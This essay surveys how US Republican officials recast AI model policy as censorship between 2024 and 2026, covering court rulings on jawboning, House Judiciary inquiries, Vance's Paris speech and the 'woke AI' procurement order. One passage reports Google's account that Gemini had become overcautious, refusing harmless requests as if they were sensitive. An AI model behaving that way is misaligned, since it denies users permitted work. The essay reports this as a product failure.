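# How Republican Officials Brought the Social Media Censorship Dispute into US AI Policy, 2024–2026

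## The social media dispute and how AI models came into it

From late 2024, Republican officials in Congress, the White House and the states began describing government and company rules for AI models as censorship, in terms they had already used about social media. They argue that the Biden administration pressured technology companies to suppress lawful speech, and that the same was starting to happen with AI. Critics respond that the social media charge was based on misread evidence, and that Republican officials have since pressured AI companies too.

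### Persuasion and coercion

Much of the dispute is about jawboning, which is informal pressure by officials on a private company to change what speech it carries or produces, without a law that requires the change. Will Duffield, who traced the word's history in 2022 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found it in use in wartime Washington, where price officials who lacked legal powers could only scold. President Kennedy later used threats of investigations and lost government contracts to stop steel producers from raising prices. The tactic appeals to officials who want to restrict speech because the First Amendment bars the government from censoring most lawful speech, while a private platform may remove what it likes. By frightening a platform, an official can get a result that no statute could achieve.

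Officials may still argue, complain and criticise forcefully. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished this from coercion in its unanimous decision in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated infractions by insurers at Lloyd's of London if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that officials may not coerce an intermediary into punishing or suppressing speech they dislike, and that an offer of leniency can be coercive, just as a threat can. Because the case was at an early stage, the justices assumed the allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

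The test is whether the official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood to convey a threat of adverse government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts look at four things:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

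No single factor decides whether an official coerced a company. Duffield had written that the law required an explicit threat, but the Court accepted in *Vullo* that an implicit one can be enough. Whether the company gave way doesn't settle the question either, since it may have been persuaded, or may have resisted a real threat.

### COVID-19 posts and the Biden White House

Platforms practised content moderation (removing, demoting, labelling or keeping what their users post) well before Joe Biden took office. Facebook had removed some false health claims since 2018 and began deleting COVID-19 posts in January 2020. The White House began sending platforms more messages in early 2021. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), officials questioned Facebook in detail about its policies, pushed it to suppress certain content and sometimes recommended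 new rules. One wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." In public, White House communications staff raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five social media users joined them that August. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, barred large parts of the government from pressing platforms to remove protected speech, and an appeals court kept a narrower version of that order.

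House Republicans ran their own inquiry through the Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio. The committee's May 2024 staff report, *The Censorship-Industrial Complex*, charged that by September 2021 the White House had coerced Facebook, YouTube and Amazon into changing their policies, and that the targeted content included true statements and satire.

The companies' own emails are the strongest material in the staff's account. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, a senior executive at Facebook, asked why the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made. A colleague replied that they had been "under pressure" from the administration "and others", and added, "We shouldn't have done it." An Amazon employee attributed changes in the company's bookstore to "criticism from the Biden people". YouTube sent the White House a draft rule on vaccine videos and asked for feedback before finalizing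 it. Clegg also urged colleagues to find ways to be responsive because Facebook had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration. That email bears most directly on coercion because it shows an executive considering what else the government could do for or to the company.

The committee's staff, however, wrote four weeks before *Vullo* and used a looser standard. They quoted the law professor Philip Hamburger's view that any government policy that reduces freedom of speech on the platforms violates the First Amendment. Proof of government influence is enough to show a violation under that view, but not under the coercion test, because a company can change its rules in response to criticism without being threatened.

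Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then gave the charge its best-known support. In the letter that Meta (2024) sent to Jordan on 26 August, he wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" to censor COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that the company had not been more outspoken. But he also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", and he described officials' frustration but no threat. Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, nevertheless said the letter "leaves no room for doubt" about an intentional assault on First Amendment rights, The Hill reported. Zuckerberg separately regretted that Meta had demoted a *New York Post* story about Biden's family after an FBI warning of Russian disinformation, though that happened in autumn 2020, when Donald Trump was president.

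Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues the opposing case in *Speech, Coercion, and the Myth of the Censorship Regime* (2025). She has a stake in the dispute because she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that the lawsuit and Jordan's inquiry both accused of helping the government to censor. DiResta argues that several famous pieces of evidence do not support the censorship claim. Doughty cited a furious email from Rob Flaherty, a White House aide, as threatening language about moderation, but Flaherty was complaining about a technical fault that cost the president's Instagram account followers. Two journalists told Jordan's committee that academics had helped to censor 22 million tweets. The real figure, DiResta writes, was about 4,700 links that researchers had flagged, and the companies took no action on 65 percent of them. In the committee's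 own interviews, a former YouTube policy manager testified about another of Flaherty's emails, "I did not take that as a threat", and DiResta reports that dozens of executives at several companies likewise declined to describe coercion.

These corrections rebut some of the worst-sounding evidence. They do less to undermine the Facebook and Amazon emails, which employees wrote at the time and not in response to a committee's questions. The testimony that DiResta quotes comes from YouTube staff, who had reason to defend their company's independence. The public talk of antitrust and Section 230 did occur, and the majority in *Murthy* also recorded it, suggesting that it was perhaps meant "as motivation". The claim that the White House influenced Facebook and Amazon seems well supported. Whether it coerced them is less clear and depends on how seriously the companies took those remarks.

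### What the courts decided

The Supreme Court did not answer that question. In June 2024, it held six to three in *Murthy* that no plaintiff had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. To get an injunction, a plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict his or her posts because of a government defendant's actions, and none had. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that many of Doughty's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous" and that platforms often used their own judgment. She also accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation choices. DiResta reads the opinion as finding that the platforms acted independently, but Barrett did not go that far. In dissent, Alito (2024) wrote that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech and that "that is what happened in this case".

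The evidence conflicts on whether the White House influenced Facebook's moderation of COVID-19 content in February 2021. According to the majority, Facebook announced tighter COVID-19 rules early that month, before White House officials had begun communicating with it. But in an internal email that the House committee obtained, Facebook staff attributed that month's removals of the laboratory-leak theory partly to "tense conversations" with the new administration.

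The case then went back to Louisiana, where Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence on standing. Before they could do so, Trump's return to office changed the defendants' position. On his first day he signed an executive order declaring that the previous administration had censored Americans online, and two of the original plaintiffs later took posts in federal health agencies. The parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and McFarland (2026) reported in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* that the case ended two days later.

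The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* is narrow. For ten years, it bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts, and officials may still call a post wrong. Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, presented the settlement as much more. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) carries the subheading "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". But the parties agreed that they were admitting nothing except where the decree states otherwise, and its passages about past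 censorship mostly quote Trump's order. The censorship claim never went through a contested trial, because by the time of the settlement the government's lawyers answered to a president who agreed with the plaintiffs.

The third case of 2024, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, concerned laws that Republican-led Florida and Texas had passed in 2021 to limit how large platforms moderate posts. The platforms' trade associations challenged the laws, and the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both lower-court judgments because neither court had examined the laws' full reach. The majority added that Facebook and YouTube engage in protected expression when they select and rank posts for their main feeds, and that a state may not override those choices to get a mix of views it prefers. Texas said it was preventing "viewpoint discrimination", but Justice Elena Kagan replied that the Court uses that phrase for what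 governments may not do to private speakers. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this whole discussion was unnecessary to the result.

### From users' posts to a model's answers

Barrett agreed with Kagan but raised a question about AI in a separate opinion. She described a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, with the tool relying on a large language model (LLM) to decide which posts those are. An LLM is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to users' requests. Barrett left open whether any human in that situation has made an expressive choice that the First Amendment protects. Her example involves AI judging what users write, but a chatbot's model writes the text itself, and its developer can shape that text at several points.

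The first source of slant is the training data. A developer trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the model picks up facts, habits of phrasing and slants from that text, including some that nobody chose. The developer then tunes the model more deliberately, using example answers written by people, or ratings of competing answers by people and other models. Tuning on ratings adjusts the model towards answers that score well, so the guidance raters receive on what counts as fair or harmful shapes the model's behaviour.

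After training, the developer, or a business building on the model, supplies standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user writes anything. A developer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining takes far longer. Filters are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. Terms of use bind the customer rather than the model, and the developer enforces them by cutting off accounts. A developer's *model policy* is its rules for what the model will say or do and what customers may use it for, and the developer can apply it through any of these means. An outsider who sees one odd answer usually can't tell which of them produced it.

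Moderation acts on a user's post, while a model policy shapes what the company's own product says. When YouTube deletes a video, it removes someone's speech, and that person can at least try to find out whether an official was behind it. When a chatbot declines a request or gives a slanted answer, the user loses an answer, but no third party's post is removed. The *Vullo* test carries over fairly easily, since an official can threaten an AI company as readily as a platform. The word "censorship" carries over less easily to a developer's own choices, and anyone who applies it to them has to argue from what readers are kept from learning. Developers can cite *Moody* to argue that those choices are protected expression, but the Court was ruling on feeds of other people's posts and did not decide the point.

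### The Gemini images

The first big public dispute over a model policy began after Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who asked for historical figures got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the tool appeared to refuse to produce images of white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". By 22 February Google had paused the feature.

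The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then Google's senior vice president in charge of search, apologised on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He gave two causes, which The Decoder (2024) reprinted. First, Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, and that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The tool treated a request for a German soldier of 1943, which mostly determines the person's race, like a request for a nurse, which leaves it open. Second, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests as though they were sensitive. He called the results "embarrassing and wrong", a description also quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*.

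Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group. His account is plausible, but it supports part of what the critics said, since Google had chosen to tune Gemini for diversity even if it had not intended these images. Both causes he gave were internal to Google, but House Republicans later claimed that federal pressure had caused the images. In July 2025, the White House used the images to justify an order on the AI models that federal agencies buy.

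## The House inquiry and Vance's Paris speech

### "Censorship's Next Frontier"

The claim that federal pressure had caused the Gemini images was part of a larger argument in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which the House Judiciary Committee's staff published on 18 December 2024. Not all House Republicans approached AI this way. On 17 December, a bipartisan task force led by California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, released a 253-page report on AI policy with 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024).

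The Judiciary staff were concerned that a government or platform could use AI to find and remove posts faster than human moderators could, and that officials could influence what AI models tell their users. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee that investigated the "weaponization" of government, recounts both concerns in her opinion article *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026). She writes that a February 2024 report had already accused the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, of paying for tools to censor speech "at scale". The December report also accused the Biden administration of trying to control the models themselves.

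That charge concerned arrangements that the administration called voluntary. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies had made the voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and bias, including promises to let outsiders test their models before release and to study the risk of bias. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published its own voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The staff wrote that AI companies had "raced to comply with the government's directives".

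Their argument runs as follows:

1. Biden officials coerced social media platforms into suppressing lawful speech.
2. AI companies deal with the same regulators and have the same reasons to fear them.
3. A company in that position can't freely refuse when officials ask it for a pledge or for access to a model.
4. The voluntary frameworks, commitments and testing agreements were therefore coercion in disguise.

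No court settled the first premise after a full trial. The second is plausible for the largest companies. By spring 2024 federal antitrust enforcers were suing Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, though the Meta case and the first Google case dated from Trump's first term. The second premise is less obvious for a small developer such as Canada's Cohere.

The third premise is the main problem. Under *Vullo*, courts consider an official's regulatory authority among other factors, but the official's conduct must also reasonably convey a threat. If authority alone were enough, every agreement between a regulated company and the government would count as coerced. The testing agreements look like an especially weak example, because NIST writes standards and had no power to fine a developer or block a release. The staff had some reason to worry about them, since an agency that sees a model early could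 ask for changes that the public never hears about. But the staff needed evidence that an official had made such a request and backed it with a threat.

The staff could make a better argument from Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Because this was a legal requirement, it was not jawboning, but it may have led companies to take the administration's informal requests more seriously.

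Some of the staff's own evidence counts against their argument. They cited a Google employee who said external testing was the only commitment the company had not already met. If so, Google gave up little by signing. The staff could answer that earlier pressure had led Google to adopt its existing practices, or that a public pledge made them harder to drop, but they would need evidence for either claim. The commitment to external testing also concerns who examines a model, not what the model may say.

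Some of the federal language that the staff objected to concerns speech more directly than the rest. The staff quoted demands that companies stop "algorithmic discrimination", which means an automated system treating people unequally, without justification, on grounds such as race or sex. Software can do this without expressing any opinion, for example by marking down women's job applications. A request to "mitigate the production of harmful and biased outputs" has much more to do with what a model says, particularly if officials decide which answers are biased.

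### The claim about Gemini

The staff wrote that federal engagement "may have caused" the Gemini images. Jordan had been pursuing this idea since March 2024, when he wrote to Alphabet, Google's parent company, about press reports that the White House might have influenced the model. *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info*, an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes him as telling the company that the committee's existing subpoena covered Gemini. The committee therefore had a subpoena and about nine months to look for a document linking an official to Gemini's tuning, but the staff still described the link only as possible.

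Google said publicly that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for exceptions, which could have happened without federal involvement. The pledge to study bias could have encouraged that tuning, but the Google employee said the company was already doing what the pledge asked, so signing it is very unlikely to have been the cause. Some other federal influence is possible, but the staff did not show any.

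The staff also described a developer's choices about training data and about which requests a model refuses as editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it protects such decisions about AI models. If it does, it would bar Biden officials from coercing a developer into making its model more cautious about bias, as well as Republican officials from coercing one into removing a slant they dislike.

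The same principle would protect Google's tuning of Gemini, as long as Google had chosen it freely. In his March 2024 letter, Jordan complained that Alphabet had "intentionally biased its AI model". That may be a fair criticism of the product, but on the staff's view of the First Amendment, the company was exercising its rights. It would be government censorship only if an official had forced the choice.

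### Vance in Paris

JD Vance had been vice president for three weeks when he addressed the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris, on 11 February 2025. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four main points:

- The administration would keep American AI "the gold standard" and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries.
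- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must remain free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs.

Vance brought up the social media dispute by criticizing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms, including on illegal content and systemic risks. He said that many American companies had to deal with the law, and he objected to its rules on removing content and "policing so-called misinformation". He said that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from preventing an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

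About three minutes later, he applied the same complaint to AI models. He warned against letting AI become "dominated by massive players looking to use the tech to censor" users or control their thoughts. He said governments, businesses and nonprofits had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He then said that hostile foreign governments use AI to rewrite history and censor speech.

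Vance thus treated three different things as one problem. Under the DSA, a government regulates how platforms handle other people's posts. An image generator's mistakes come from a company's own product, and authoritarian states censor their own people or those of other countries. Vance offered no evidence that officials had caused the images, and by blaming governments, businesses and nonprofits together he avoided the question the House staff's argument depended on. He also did not name the AI Act, the EU law written specifically for AI.

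Vance promised that the administration "will ensure" that AI systems developed in America are free from ideological bias, a remedy that fits poorly with the staff report. Somebody would have to decide what counts as bias, and the government cannot simply impose its own answer if a developer's choices are protected editorial decisions. The promise alone isn't a threat, because Vance did not say how the administration would keep it, and a government can praise, criticise or choose what it buys without coercing anyone.

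Vance and the staff also described the companies' motives differently. In the staff's account, large developers accepted safety measures because they feared the government. Vance suspected that they wanted such measures to hold back competitors. He said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are often those who already have an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Both accounts could be true of different companies or measures. But evidence that a company sought a rule for its own advantage is also evidence that it was not coerced into accepting that rule.

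Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety", but said near the end of his speech that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". He called for a focus on opportunity and did not say which safety concerns still deserved attention.

European leaders defended regulation but did not reject everything Vance said. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the same summit that AI had to be safe to win people's confidence and that a single set of EU rules was good for business, but she also promised to cut red tape. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which about sixty countries, including France, India and China, had endorsed.

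Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US company Anthropic, criticised the summit as a whole, calling it a "missed opportunity" and asking for more urgency about the technology's risks. Vance could have replied that Amodei ran the kind of established company whose requests for safety rules deserve suspicion. That would be a reason to examine Amodei's motives, but it wouldn't show that he was wrong about the risks.

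Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee later disputed Vance and Jordan's shared description of the DSA. Their *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the law's duty to remove illegal content with American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright. The comparison answers the charge that any removal duty is censorship, but it is less effective against Vance's objection to rules on misinformation, because misinformation is often legal and the DSA's duties on systemic risks extend beyond illegal posts.

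### Letters to sixteen companies

On 13 March 2025, a month after the speech, Jordan asked sixteen technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the recipients as Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These were the same sixteen that had made the voluntary commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI had not made them and received no letter.

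In his letters, Jordan asked how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor speech between 1 January 2020 and 20 January 2025. Trump was president for the first year of that period. The companies had until 27 March to respond.

Jordan's request applied the vocabulary of social media to every stage of an AI system. It covered the "moderation", suppression or restriction of a model's training data, inputs and outputs. In Jordan's usage, a developer moderates when it leaves a website out of its training data, blocks a user's prompt or adjusts an answer. Developers do these things constantly, for reasons that include copyright, quality and safety. A broad definition is useful to an investigator who doesn't know where officials might have applied pressure, but documents about "moderation" would show little until someone separated ordinary engineering from changes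 that officials had asked for.

Much of the press called the letters subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to produce documents. Engadget's headline was *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Billy House (2025) of Bloomberg correctly called them letters in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*. The letters asked for documents and told the companies to preserve relevant records. The House Judiciary Committee's index, *Letters*, marks other demands from the same weeks as subpoenas, but not these.

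In his letters, Jordan requested records of past contacts and did not ask any company to change a model, which matters for judging whether the letters were government pressure. A company might still have worried about what a committee with subpoena power would do next, but a request for records is a normal part of congressional oversight and by itself falls well short of a threat to punish speech.

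### What the inquiry produced

Jordan later subpoenaed one of these companies, OpenAI, but about a different subject. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that on 5 November 2025 he demanded the company's communications with foreign governments. He was concerned that rules on disinformation and harmful content in the EU, Britain and Brazil could limit what Americans see, because companies tend to apply one policy worldwide.

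The demand rested partly on the claim that ChatGPT counted as a "very large online platform" under the DSA, a category with extra duties, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). The claim was premature, since Jahangir (2025) had reported a week earlier, in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that the European Commission was still considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Jordan did have reason to expect some designation, because ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well over the threshold of 45 million. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with duties that begin in January 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

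The foreign inquiry has produced much more than the one about Biden and AI. Jordan subpoenaed eight technology companies about foreign censorship in February 2025, before he sent the AI letters. By March 2026 companies had handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with European officials, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). That month Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that their subpoenas still applied and covered auto-deleting messages. Ten of the sixteen companies that received the AI letters, including Anthropic and Nvidia, are not listed in the committee's index as receiving any subpoena. The index is incomplete, since it omits the November demand to OpenAI, so some of them may have received one.

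In February 2026 the staff published a long report based on these documents, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Its main findings concern social media, and a footnote records the OpenAI subpoena. In the committee's summary, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), the staff argue that European initiatives described as "voluntary" were not voluntary. They had argued much the same about the Biden commitments, but this time they had documents from inside the companies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called the allegations "pure nonsense", SpaceDaily reported.

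Alphabet was under more pressure than most of the sixteen companies. A week before the AI letters, Jordan had subpoenaed it about censorship and the Biden administration. In September 2025 its lawyers told him that Biden officials had pressed the company over COVID-19 content on YouTube that broke none of its rules, and that no government should try to dictate its moderation. They also said YouTube would let some banned creators return. Jordan presented the letter as a victory. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) called it ironic that the company yielded to a powerful chairman in a letter that condemned yielding to government. The criticism has some force, because a concession made under subpoena is weaker evidence than emails that employees wrote at the time. The letter was about YouTube and did not support the claim about Gemini.

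The committee appears to have published nothing about what the companies sent back in response to the sixteen AI letters. The reports that the House Judiciary Committee Republicans featured on their home page in November 2026 covered subjects such as sports broadcasting, immigration and Brazilian censorship, and none was about AI models. When Hageman argued for her Preventing AI Censorship Act in July 2026, her evidence of pressure on AI developers still came from the December 2024 report. She said the bill would let people sue federal officials who use AI to violate their speech rights, but she did not say that it would help a developer whom officials had pressed to change its model.

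## The order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing

### What the order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, five months after Vance promised in Paris that American AI would be free from ideological bias. The order covers only the LLMs that federal agencies buy.

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives three examples of the problem without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, an evident reference to Gemini. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made images celebrating those of people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These examples show that models have given absurd answers, but not how often. Two of the three concern images, while the order's binding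 terms apply to models that write text.

Trump blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). His description of it includes distorting facts about race or sex, which is a complaint about accuracy, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official could use this second complaint, which is about ideas, against a model that merely explained one of those concepts.

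Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs that developers have built in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

- "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

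The exception weakens the second principle considerably. A model may give a socialist critique of a tax to a user who asks for one. A vendor may also disclose the judgments it has built in, through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded in the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) that a company that discloses its system prompt is "ideologically neutral" under the order. On that reading, a vendor could sell an agency a model instructed to favour diversity, as long as users could see the instruction. The model could still fail the truth-seeking principle if it got history wrong.

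Contracts must also require the vendor to pay the cost of decommissioning the model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time. Trump added that the government should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

On the same day, the administration published its broader AI Action Plan, which recommended removing "misinformation", DEI and "climate change" from NIST's framework for managing AI risks, the voluntary guidance that House Republicans had treated as disguised coercion. But "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework, according to *Trump’s woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem*, an analysis by the free-market think tank R Street. Because the guidance is voluntary, deleting words from it doesn't oblige developers to do anything unless an agency writes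 the guidance into its contracts.

### One vendor and the budget office's memo

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memo M-26-04. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

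Imagine a company that wants to sell an agency a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits. The agency must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- tutorials, guides or other resources for users
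- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

A large developer would normally have the first three already. But because the public will use this chatbot, the agency may decide to ask for more, such as the system prompt and the types of output that the company restricts through "content moderation and safety filters". Vought took that phrase from social media, but he told agencies to find out about the filters, not to demand their removal. An agency can also ask whether the company changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including the European rules that Vance and Jordan object to and the laws of American states.

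The agency can also request the results of political bias tests. Vought's example is a test with paired prompts. A tester might ask the chatbot to argue for stricter gun laws and then for looser ones, and check whether it refuses one request or writes a weaker argument for one side. The company can run these tests itself, and Vought set no pass mark. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects to the self-testing and the lack of detail. Hickok (2026) warns in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors could meet the documentation requirement with generic answers.

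Vought told agencies to take into account that a company reselling another developer's model may not have all this information. He also told them to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

An agency employee who gets a slanted answer from the chatbot can complain to the company, and the agency must also have its own process for such reports. The memo does not guarantee members of the public who use the chatbot any way to complain to the government. Hickok's objection that complaints usually go only to the vendor, which then judges its own product, therefore applies less to employees than to the public.

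If the agency agrees that the answer broke the rules, it can ask the vendor to correct the problem. Vought told agencies to write contracts that let them terminate for default if the vendor refuses. A vendor should not lose its contract over a single bad answer if it is willing to fix the cause.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should also change existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the requirements to them as far as practicable. The memo expires two years after it was issued unless the OMB director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date.

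### What agencies wrote into contracts

On 8 May 2026, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers how to apply the memo. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories, because officials found the policy too complex to apply to research for now.

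The department's contract clause is stricter than the order in two ways. The order bars developers from intentionally encoding ideological judgments, but under the clause a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whatever the cause. The order also allows judgments that the vendor has disclosed, while the clause makes an exception only for users who explicitly request a perspective. A vendor that published a slanted system prompt might therefore satisfy the order and still break its contract.

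If the department finds systematic bias, the vendor must propose and carry out a remedy at its own expense, which can include changing the model. A vendor that does not comply risks losing payment and eventually the contract. The clause names no ideology, and it requires tests for demographic as well as political bias. In its letter, the department also tells contracting officers that AI systems need to comply with NIST's risk framework guidance. House Republicans had complained about federal demands to reduce biased outputs and about pressure to follow that framework, and a Republican administration has now made both conditions of sale. A company can avoid these conditions by not selling to the department, but the conditions show that the dispute is partly about who defines bias.

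The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for use across the government, softened its proposed AI contract clause after strong objections from industry. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) named DEI as an example of an ideological dogma and made vendors liable for decommissioning costs without first giving them a chance to fix the problem. In June 2026, GSA removed the mention of DEI and added written notice and a chance to fix problems.

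Companies still objected. A contractors' association wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which offers other developers' models through its own platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The companies mostly objected to being responsible for someone else's product, not to the administration's politics.

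The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. GSA also capped decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could cover a great deal, and may suspend the model's use at any time.

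Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes with "Hallelujah" and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Others quoted in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, were more cautious. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw less room for political abuse than before, but thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

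The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October, seven months after the deadline for updating policies. John Tenaglia, the official in charge of its contracting policy, told buyers that they had to comply with the White House directives but could adapt the language to each purchase, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

There is little sign so far that agencies have punished anyone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in late March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any, but that was only two weeks after the agencies' deadline and too early to judge. The October reports by Will and Harper mention no contract that an agency had refused or ended under the order, though both covered contract language,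 not enforcement.

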